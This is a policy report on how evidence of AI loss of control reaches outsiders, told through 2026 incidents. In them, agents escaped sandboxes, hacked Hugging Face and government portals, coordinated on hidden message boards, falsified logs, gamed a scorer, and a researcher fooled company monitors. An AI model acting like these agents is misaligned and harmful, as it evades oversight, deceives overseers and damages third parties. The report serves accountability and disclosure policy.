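# Disclosing evidence of loss of control at AI companies: reporting duties, whistleblowing and external investigations

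## What loss of control means and who sees the evidence

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Policy documents call these companies frontier developers, though each law sets its own threshold for which companies qualify. Their models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Agents sometimes do things that nobody authorised. Several such events became public in 2026, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was training and testing.

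The developer is usually the first to learn of a loss-of-control event, and may be the only party that ever does, because its staff run the model and keep the records. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have begun to require companies to disclose some of this evidence. How much a company should have to disclose, and to whom, depends in part on what the evidence is supposed to show.

### Loss of control and its neighbours

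As a working definition, loss of control is a state in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer does not notice or cannot promptly stop it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) also take the developer's point of view in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They consider control lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

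Misalignment is narrower than loss of control and means that a model has aims, or shows behaviour, that its developer did not intend. Uuk and colleagues point out that a misaligned model can still be under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. A model that robustly pursues what its developer intends stays controllable regardless of those safeguards. In misuse, a person tells the model to do harm and the model complies. In an ordinary security breach, an intruder gets into a system or steals something, such as a model's weights (the numerical parameters set during training), and the model itself need not have done anything.

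These categories overlap. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot acted against the wishes of its maker and its user, but a human attacker was directing it, so most people would class the case as a security incident. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, does not try to separate the categories. Its term for the theft of weights covers transfers by an intruder and by the model itself, and its list of insider threats includes both AI models and disgruntled employees. That is sensible for a first alert, when a security team may not yet know whether an intruder or the model is responsible.

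### A low bar and a high one

The working definition sets a much lower bar than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) deliberately adopts the stricter wording because catastrophic cases merit a different urgency from worrying ones. At the other extreme, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count any scenario in which a system operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. A practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, called the term "poorly defined to date", which seems fair.

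Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared the competing definitions, found no consensus, and proposed three degrees of loss of control instead. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. The working definition covers all three and does not require an AI to take power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it.

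A low bar allows the term to be used loosely, which Stix and colleagues worry will lead to "crying wolf" and make the whole subject look speculative. Anyone who reports a loss of control in the low-bar sense should therefore say how much control was lost. The high bar is worse for disclosure, because a company that waited until control was impossible to regain would have nobody left who could act on the disclosure.

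The two most important legal texts fall between these extremes. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the ways a model might create a catastrophic risk. The working definition doesn't include the user. "Evading" also suggests that the model actively avoids control, so a model that did the wrong thing while nobody was looking would not clearly fit. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of damage. The statute separately lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident, but doesn't define it and covers it only where it causes death or bodily injury.

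The EU Code of Practice describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require a minimum number of deaths. This is closer to the working definition, but the two still differ. If staff could shut a model down at any moment but do not know that they should, they have lost control under the working definition, though they arguably still have the ability described in the Code.

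In this report, an agent incident is an event in which agents went beyond what their developer or user had authorised, whether or not anyone came to harm. Ezell and colleagues, by contrast, use "incident" only for events that cause harm, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly cause it. A near miss is an incident that caused no serious harm but could have done so. An event can be both a loss of control and a near miss, because the first term concerns oversight and the second concerns damage. Both would apply if an agent moved through a network for days without anybody noticing and happened to break nothing.

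### What the evidence consists of

Most of what anyone could know about an agent incident sits in the following kinds of material.

| Evidence | Who normally holds it | How it can be lost | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, with chains of thought | The developer; sometimes a customer | Short retention periods; training that drives plans out of the written reasoning | Whether the company's account matches the agent's steps |
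| Monitoring alerts | The developer's safety or security staff | A disabled or fooled monitor; alerts that nobody reads | The time from event to alert, to human review, to shutdown |
| Infrastructure logs (network traffic, file access, account use) | The developer; its cloud provider; any firm the agent reached | Overwriting; deletion by the agent | Whether two organisations' logs agree |
| Evaluation results | The developer; outside evaluators | Selective publication; withdrawal of the model version | Whether the same test on the same model gives the same result |
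| Staff judgement | Employees and contractors | Departures; silence; nothing in writing | Whether separate interviews and dated messages agree |

A transcript is the record of what an agent did in one run. It often includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Ezell and colleagues listed the information an investigator might want and asked which causes each item could reveal: faults in the system, in its surroundings, or in the way the agent handled the task. In an agent's activity log, only the reasoning, the responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps could help reveal all three.

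Transcripts may also be deleted before anyone notices an incident. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. There are good privacy reasons for this, but an incident discovered after six weeks may have no transcript left. The Code of Practice requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years, but that helps only if someone has recognised the incident and gathered the material.

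Even a preserved transcript can be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which an OpenAI agent clearly stated its plan to cheat on a coding test in its chain of thought. Penalising such reasoning in training could teach models to hide the behaviour. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the reasoning that produced its action. Written reasoning remains useful for now, though. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI models, found that the most advanced models still relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks.

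METR also tested the monitors at Anthropic. One of its researchers spent some weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's own notes and brainstorming. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, and an outsider who wants to rely on it has to know what the monitors covered.

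Infrastructure logs are the only item in the table that an unwilling third party may also have a copy of, but that party may not have read it. The newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026)) reported that Anthropic's models had got out of test environments and reached real companies' servers, and that two affected firms learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

The public sees more evaluation results than any other kind of evidence, and these results are the furthest from daily operations. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies on eight properties relevant to loss of control, such as deception and self-replication. They judged that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. None of the studies scored high on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.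 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the evidence as relevant to component abilities, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

Staff judgement is the hardest item to check and sometimes the most informative. An engineer may know that a fix was cosmetic, or that a team has stopped reading its alerts, even if no document shows it. Outsiders have weaker evidence. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues note that these collections lack the activity logs, system details and tool records needed to find a cause.

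### Why the earliest evidence stays inside

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without a public release. Companies tend to use new models for real work internally first. No customers are involved who could complain, and the company owns both the agent and the machines it runs on. If an agent oversteps its task on an internal server, the only traces are in that company's records.

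In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an unusual assessment by METR of the agents they used in-house. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents were plausibly able, and had plausible reasons, to begin a "rogue deployment" on a very small scale. METR uses the term for agents that operate by themselves when nobody at the company has approved it or is aware of it. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. A rogue deployment is nearly a textbook case of loss of control under the working definition, and only the company would be in a position to see it start.

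Public documents arrive later. SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so companies publish their transparency report when they release the model. They send summaries of the risks of internal use to a state office in confidence. Academic work is slower still. The study by Uuk and colleagues appeared in October 2026 and covers systems available up to mid-2025.

### Four hard cases

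An agent can leave its test environment because somebody set the environment up wrongly. The Anthropic escapes happened this way, through misconfigured network isolation at an outside testing partner. If the developer notices at once and stops the run, this is an agent incident, and also a near miss if the agent could have done serious damage. If nobody notices, it is a loss of control under the working definition, whatever the model was "trying" to do. Many engineers would instead call it a containment failure, with the fault on the human side. They have a point about blame, but it is still a loss of control because the developer did not intend its model to touch real servers and did not know that it was doing so.

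An agent that knowingly exceeds its task looks worse, but if the developer promptly stops it, the event is an agent incident and perhaps a near miss, not a loss of control. "Knowingly" means that the agent's written reasoning or sequence of actions in the transcript indicates it had registered the limit. METR grades incidents by this kind of overreach and, separately, by deceptiveness. Whether the developer acted promptly can be hard to judge. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent on a search task found a gap in its network filter and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, according to Wu (吴) (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, yet the run ended only after two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.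 On the working definition, those hours look like a brief loss of control at the mildest degree.

When a model deceives its developer only in a test built to provoke deception, that is an evaluation result, not a loss of control or a near miss, because the developer set up the situation and was monitoring it. Similarly, under SB 53, deception that subverts a developer's controls can be a reportable incident, but not inside an evaluation designed to elicit it. People disagree about how much weight such results deserve. METR gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations in its own assessment. Uuk and colleagues share the worry about artificial settings, but point out that for the most dangerous properties, no responsible experiment may ever be realistic enough. Dismissing every provoked result would then mean waiting for the dangerous behavior to occur outside a test.

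The last case is misconduct that the developer notices a week late. Under the working definition it is a loss of control even if staff could have ended it with one command, because for a week nobody knew to give the command. It may also be a near miss. It does not qualify under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because it is neither catastrophic nor hard to reverse. Whether it qualifies under the EU wording depends on how much weight one gives to "reliably", and California's list covers it as a loss of control only if someone was hurt. The choice of definition affects what outsiders hear more in this case than in the others. Such a case is plausible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the Hugging Face hack as lasting several days, with agents coordinating it on an unsanctioned message board.

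### Three ways out, and who is at the other end

People outside a company can get evidence from the company's own reports, from insiders who disclose it, or from external investigations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended versions of all three, on the principle of "trust but verify".

The company has the fullest records and can report fastest, but it also chooses what to include unless a reporting duty (a legal obligation to notify an authority of specified events within a set time) fixes the contents. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses evidence of danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. They can reveal what the company left out, but they may have seen only part of the evidence and may be risking their job. External investigators can compare records and question staff, but their access depends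 on the company's consent or on legal powers to demand documents and testimony.

Who receives the evidence matters as much as how it reaches them. A regulator can receive trade secrets in confidence and may be able to order a remedy. A legislature can change the law, and it can call witnesses in public, as a US Senate subcommittee did on 30 September 2026 when METR's president testified on agent incidents (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). An independent evaluator such as METR can interpret a transcript but cannot compel anyone to act on it. Journalists can reach a wide audience but will often struggle to authenticate technical records. The public tends to be the last to see the evidence. Under SB 53, incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's annual reports on them, due from January 2027, will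 be anonymised and aggregated.

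## How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

The public learned about the agent incidents of 2026 from the companies that ran the agents, the organisations whose systems the agents reached, and researchers and journalists who investigated. The incidents did not become public in the order they happened. When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, hardly anyone knew that other agents had already hacked an Australian government portal and three companies and taken over a German wiki.

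### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release were both involved in the incident that followed, and the prototype did most of the damage.

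From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a software-package service inside OpenAI's research network. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using login credentials they found exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. By 13 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents had run code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure. They got from one worker to several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

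At OpenAI's request, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, analysed the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them went on to join the attack. Some agents also falsified logs of their own actions.

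OpenAI first described the agents as searching for the test's solutions. An outside analysis by METR and Redwood later concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers before the attack, and that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make those answers look legitimate.

Both companies' accounts agree that Hugging Face was the first to detect and announce the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face said it had caught the intruder earlier that week, when its monitoring software linked several suspicious signals, and had told law enforcement. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to a model they could run on their own machines and reconstructed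 more than 17,000 recorded events. The company believed that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it still did not know which model was behind it or whose agents these were.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged odd activity inside the company's network. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced its role the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) gives the same order of events.

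In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the activity behind the alert of 19 July, but according to the technical report, that activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. OpenAI recognised its agents as the intruders only by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's. If Hugging Face had missed the break-in or kept quiet about it, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it made the connection and told the public a day later, labelling its findings preliminary.

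OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to its technical report, the message board began with notes that agents left for one another in mid-May. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed under the load, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, and the next day OpenAI told JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

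OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." It also wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped in early July how significant the message board was. It is hard to say when the company knew about the incidents, because some employees had seen agents break out onto the internet eight weeks before the public heard anything, but the people with the authority to act apparently did not have the whole picture until 20 July.

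On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. It said it had found nothing else as severe, "based on our review to date". Fortune (2026) covered Hugging Face's 23-page post-mortem at the end of July, four weeks before OpenAI published its own full account on 26 August. Forlini found OpenAI's account less technical than Hugging Face's. It left out the prompt that the agents had received and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August.

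### The German wiki

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits between May and June to DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. The agents used the wiki as another message board, where they swapped tips on cheating in the tasks OpenAI had set them. The wiki was public, but nobody outside OpenAI seems to have noticed the edits until late August.

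Reuters broke the story on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), drawing on new outside research and two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not fully address the allegation about executives.

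OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki. It said it had not announced the incident because it resembled other cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and because the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. The industry did lack a standard, and OpenAI promised to publish its own reporting framework within weeks. The similarity to earlier cases is a weaker excuse, because the wiki belonged to somebody else, and an owner whose site has been overrun by agents gains little from knowing that the same thing has happened elsewhere.

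The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when it received the report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI told the regulator well before it told the public or only after Reuters called.

### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

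Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November at a senator's request. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had begun reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about four weeks later, on 10 September.

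The five-paragraph email went to an inbox where the public can report security flaws, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier that month.

The government was slow too. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, so nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Its security team confirmed on 15 September that the flaw existed. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Meanwhile, government staff worried in their messages that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready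 to. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's own announcement on 24 September.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a post dated 28 September. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company had by then identified four agencies whose systems its models reached in June. OpenAI later gave notice of a sixth government site.

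Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes his opening statement: "That should not have happened. We also should have handled our response better." The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) also reports that OpenAI conceded it had botched its response. At the same hearing, Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

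A company has some reason to finish investigating before it notifies anyone, but that does not explain OpenAI's delay well. A search through billions of runs will turn up false leads, and a hasty notice could name the wrong agency or raise an alarm over a harmless visit. The search is also expensive. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI put its cost at more than 500,000 dollars a day. But after four weeks, OpenAI sent the agency five paragraphs and an offer of a briefing, which it could presumably have sent in August. Services Australia could still confirm the flaw in mid-September, so anyone else who found it could evidently have used it to enter the portal until then. In July, OpenAI had shared preliminary findings within a day, though in that case the victim had gone public first.

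OpenAI published the technical report on Hugging Face two weeks after its security team had documented the Medicare breach and two weeks before it told Australia. It had not promised to cover other incidents in the report, but readers in late August had no way of knowing that a government system had also been breached.

### US government websites

On 25 September, the day after Australia's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. They visited two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and accessed Census Bureau data. In *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Huamani and Burke (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the information was publicly available and that OpenAI had found no use of SEC credentials and no changes to the SEC's systems,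 which would make this the mildest incident of the year.

On the same day, the research lab Transluce reported signs that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had attempted a crude hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no sign of impact. Transluce had worked from data on the open web, some of which gave new details about OpenAI agents' visits to government sites, and had brought this to OpenAI's attention. It is hard to say how much of the disclosure was OpenAI's own initiative, because the company was already reviewing its agents' use of the internet and notifying organisations as it went, but it also knew that an outside group had some of the same evidence.

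Transluce found further activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. It could not clearly attribute some of that activity to OpenAI. A developer can check a trace found by outsiders against its own logs, but a researcher who has only the trace may never learn whose agent left it. The agency that runs the website may not know that an agent was involved.

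### Google, Anthropic and a shared tester

In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for several developers. Irregular had told the model to retrieve information from a fictional company inside a test environment. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model had internet access that Irregular had not meant to give it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, described the methods as basic. Gemini guessed passwords to get into one company and used credentials it found in a public repository to get into the other two. Sabin reported that it stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

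Google said the model had taken the three websites to be part of the test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, thought the details pointed to human error, and added that Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems it entered. Human error seems a fair reading of the cause, but a careless test set-up doesn't make the event less worth reporting, particularly when other developers use the same tester.

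Irregular's spokesperson told Sabin that the firm had notified "relevant labs" in late July. Google confirmed the hacks on 18 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only because the newspaper asked for comment. Google's vice-president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that her team had contacted the affected companies, though she gave no date, and had worked with the tester on changes to its procedures. Until September, Google kept the incident from the public and from anyone outside the industry who might have asked whether other tests had the same fault.

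Irregular confirmed that the same security problems had led to similar incidents in tests of other developers' models, and Sabin lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies affected by comparable breaches. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations of how the internet-enabled tests would run.

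Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs, found that its Claude models had left test environments and reached real companies' systems, and said so publicly during the summer, weeks before Google did. Kerns refers to three companies hacked by Claude. Anthropic also published a report that Fischer and Presta call comprehensive. This is the clearest example in 2026 of a developer disclosing its own agents' misconduct. The review may not have been spontaneous, since Anthropic may have begun it after Irregular notified the labs in late July. But Google apparently received the same notice and said nothing publicly until September.

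### How long disclosure took

The table gives the intervals as far as the companies, governments and reporters have established them. "Unclear" means that nobody has established a date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party heard from the developer | Who made it public, and when | From event to publication | From developer's knowledge to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
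| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8–13 July | 20 July; staff saw earlier signs from late May | 20 July, after detecting it itself | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | 3 days; 8 days to OpenAI's admission | 1 day |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | May–June | Unclear; weeks earlier, according to staff | Unclear | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | 2 to 4 months | Unclear |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Australian government, 24 September | 14 weeks | At least 6 weeks |
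| US government websites (OpenAI) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI and Transluce, 25 September | Unclear | Unclear |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July, by Irregular's account | Unclear | *Wall Street Journal*, 18 September | About 4 months | 7 to 8 weeks |
| Real companies reached in tests (Anthropic) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic, summer | Unclear | Unclear |

The long delays had more than one cause. The Medicare breach was announced 14 weeks after it happened. For about eight of those weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for another four it knew but said nothing. The Australian government was responsible for the last two. A rule requiring prompt reporting could have removed the four weeks of silence, but only better monitoring or an earlier review would have shortened the first eight. Google's case looks similar, in that two months or more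 passed before Irregular's notice and nearly two months after it.

OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring. Forlini reported in August that the company was scrutinizing agents' chains of thought much more and watching more closely which tools they used.

Outsiders were the first to tell the public about four of the six incidents. Hugging Face had customers to warn, the Australian government was accountable for its own portal, and the researchers and reporters were looking for news that OpenAI or Google had not disclosed. Only Anthropic was clearly the first to disclose what its own agents had done. OpenAI still deserves some credit for the Medicare case, because its own review found the breach, which Services Australia had not noticed.

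These six cases can't show what share of incidents developers conceal, because nobody knows how many incidents there were. The incidents that outsiders discovered all left traces on systems the developer didn't own, because outsiders have no way to discover the others. Agents controlled the Artifactory server inside OpenAI's network for more than a week around the start of July, and the public has the details mainly because OpenAI had to explain the attack on Hugging Face that followed. The technical report that explained the attack also disclosed that on 26 May, in an unrelated run, agents had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. Without the July attack, OpenAI might never have disclosed either event.

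OpenAI's prominence in the table is also hard to interpret. Its agents may have misbehaved more than other companies' agents, but its incidents were also more likely to surface, because OpenAI searched billions of old runs after July and outside researchers were paying it unusual attention. A developer missing from the table may have had no incidents, not looked for any, or found some and not disclosed them.

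## The argument for compulsory disclosure, premise by premise

In 2026 the public often heard about agent incidents months late, and usually from somebody other than the developer. That is a reason for complaint but not yet a reason for a law. The argument for making companies disclose evidence of lost control rests on five premises:

1. Insiders see the evidence first.
2. Companies have reasons to delay or withhold it.
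3. The harm can fall on people outside the company.
4. Outsiders could act usefully on the evidence.
5. Voluntary disclosure is not enough.

Together, the premises imply that outsiders have a claim to the evidence because they may be the ones harmed, and that they need a law to obtain it because the people who hold it may prefer to keep it to themselves. Even if every premise is true, a badly designed law could do more harm than good, so the argument also depends on the downsides of a reporting duty.

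### Premise 1: insiders see the evidence first

Hardly anyone disputes that, as Bommasani and colleagues write, frontier developers have the fullest information about their models' abilities and risks. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that hardly anyone except current and former staff can hold these companies to account as long as governments do not oversee them effectively (quoted in The Drum, *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up*, 2024).

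The Hugging Face attack is an awkward case for this premise. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), signed by dozens of advocacy groups, complains that the intrusion "went unnoticed by OpenAI for a week". Hugging Face did notice it, and a developer that knows less than its victim doesn't seem to have privileged access to the evidence.

But OpenAI had the evidence all along, in logs and transcripts recorded as the attack happened. Hugging Face could tell from its own records that there was an intruder, but not who it was. So insiders hold the evidence first but don't always read it first. A legal duty that begins when a company knows of an incident would arguably have required nothing from OpenAI about this attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

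The premise needs no such correction for incidents that stay on the company's own machines.

### Premise 2: companies have reasons to delay or withhold it

A company that reports an agent incident risks lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and bad press. The 2024 letter's signatories thought money was the main problem. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

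Companies in other industries have done much worse than delay disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83%, but the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to accuse AI developers of the same motives. The comparison is also loose because those companies misled the public about their main product for decades, whereas the known delays of 2026 lasted weeks or months and concerned single events.

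Companies also have reasons to disclose dangers. By April 2026, Anthropic had learned that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), Anthropic withheld the model from the public, published a detailed account of it, briefed the government and helped other companies patch the flaws. Alarming news can also be good advertising, so one might expect companies to disclose too much. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) blames "self-serving hype" about the Hugging Face breach for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

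AI companies will probably disclose some things voluntarily. A model's talent for finding software flaws shows that its developer has built something powerful, so the developer has a reason to publicise it. An agent getting loose in a government portal is embarrassing, because it shows customers that the company can't keep track of what it has built. Anthropic did volunteer its own agents' escapes in the summer of 2026, so embarrassment doesn't always prevent disclosure, but it does discourage it.

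A company may also withhold evidence without acting in bad faith. In June 2026 the US government treated a possible jailbreak (a way to get a model past its safeguards) as grounds for recalling an Anthropic model. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. The Decoder gave little weight to the accusation that Anthropic had known of the risk and stayed silent, since anyone who works closely with these models knows that people can hack them. Whoever was right, a company that expects this kind of reaction has a reason to keep quiet about the next flaw, even if its managers favour openness in principle.

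### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that disclosing an incident costs a company 100, counting lost sales, legal fees and embarrassment. Concealing it costs nothing if nobody finds out and 300 if somebody does. If *p* is the chance of discovery, concealment costs 300*p* on average. A company that cares only about its own costs will therefore disclose only if 300*p* is more than 100, or *p* is more than one third.

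Now suppose five insiders know about the incident and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance of discovery is about 23%. Concealment costs 68 on average, and the company keeps quiet. If each insider's chance of reporting rises to 10%, the chance of discovery rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Concealment then costs 123 on average, and the company discloses. The company switches to disclosure when each insider's chance of reporting reaches about 7.8%.

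A fairly small change in insiders' willingness to report can thus reverse the company's decision, and once the company discloses, no insider has to take the risk of reporting. Even if insiders' willingness to report stayed at 5%, lawmakers could get the company to disclose by raising the cost of discovered concealment above about 442. They could also do it by lowering the cost of disclosure below 68, for instance by reducing penalties for companies that report themselves.

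Outsiders can discover incidents too. If a victim or researcher has an independent 20% chance of doing so, on top of the insiders' 5% each, the total chance of exposure rises to 38%, which is enough to make the company disclose. Outsiders don't raise that chance when an incident is confined to the company's own servers. If companies reason at all like this, the incidents they disclose voluntarily will tend to be the ones that somebody else might have found anyway.

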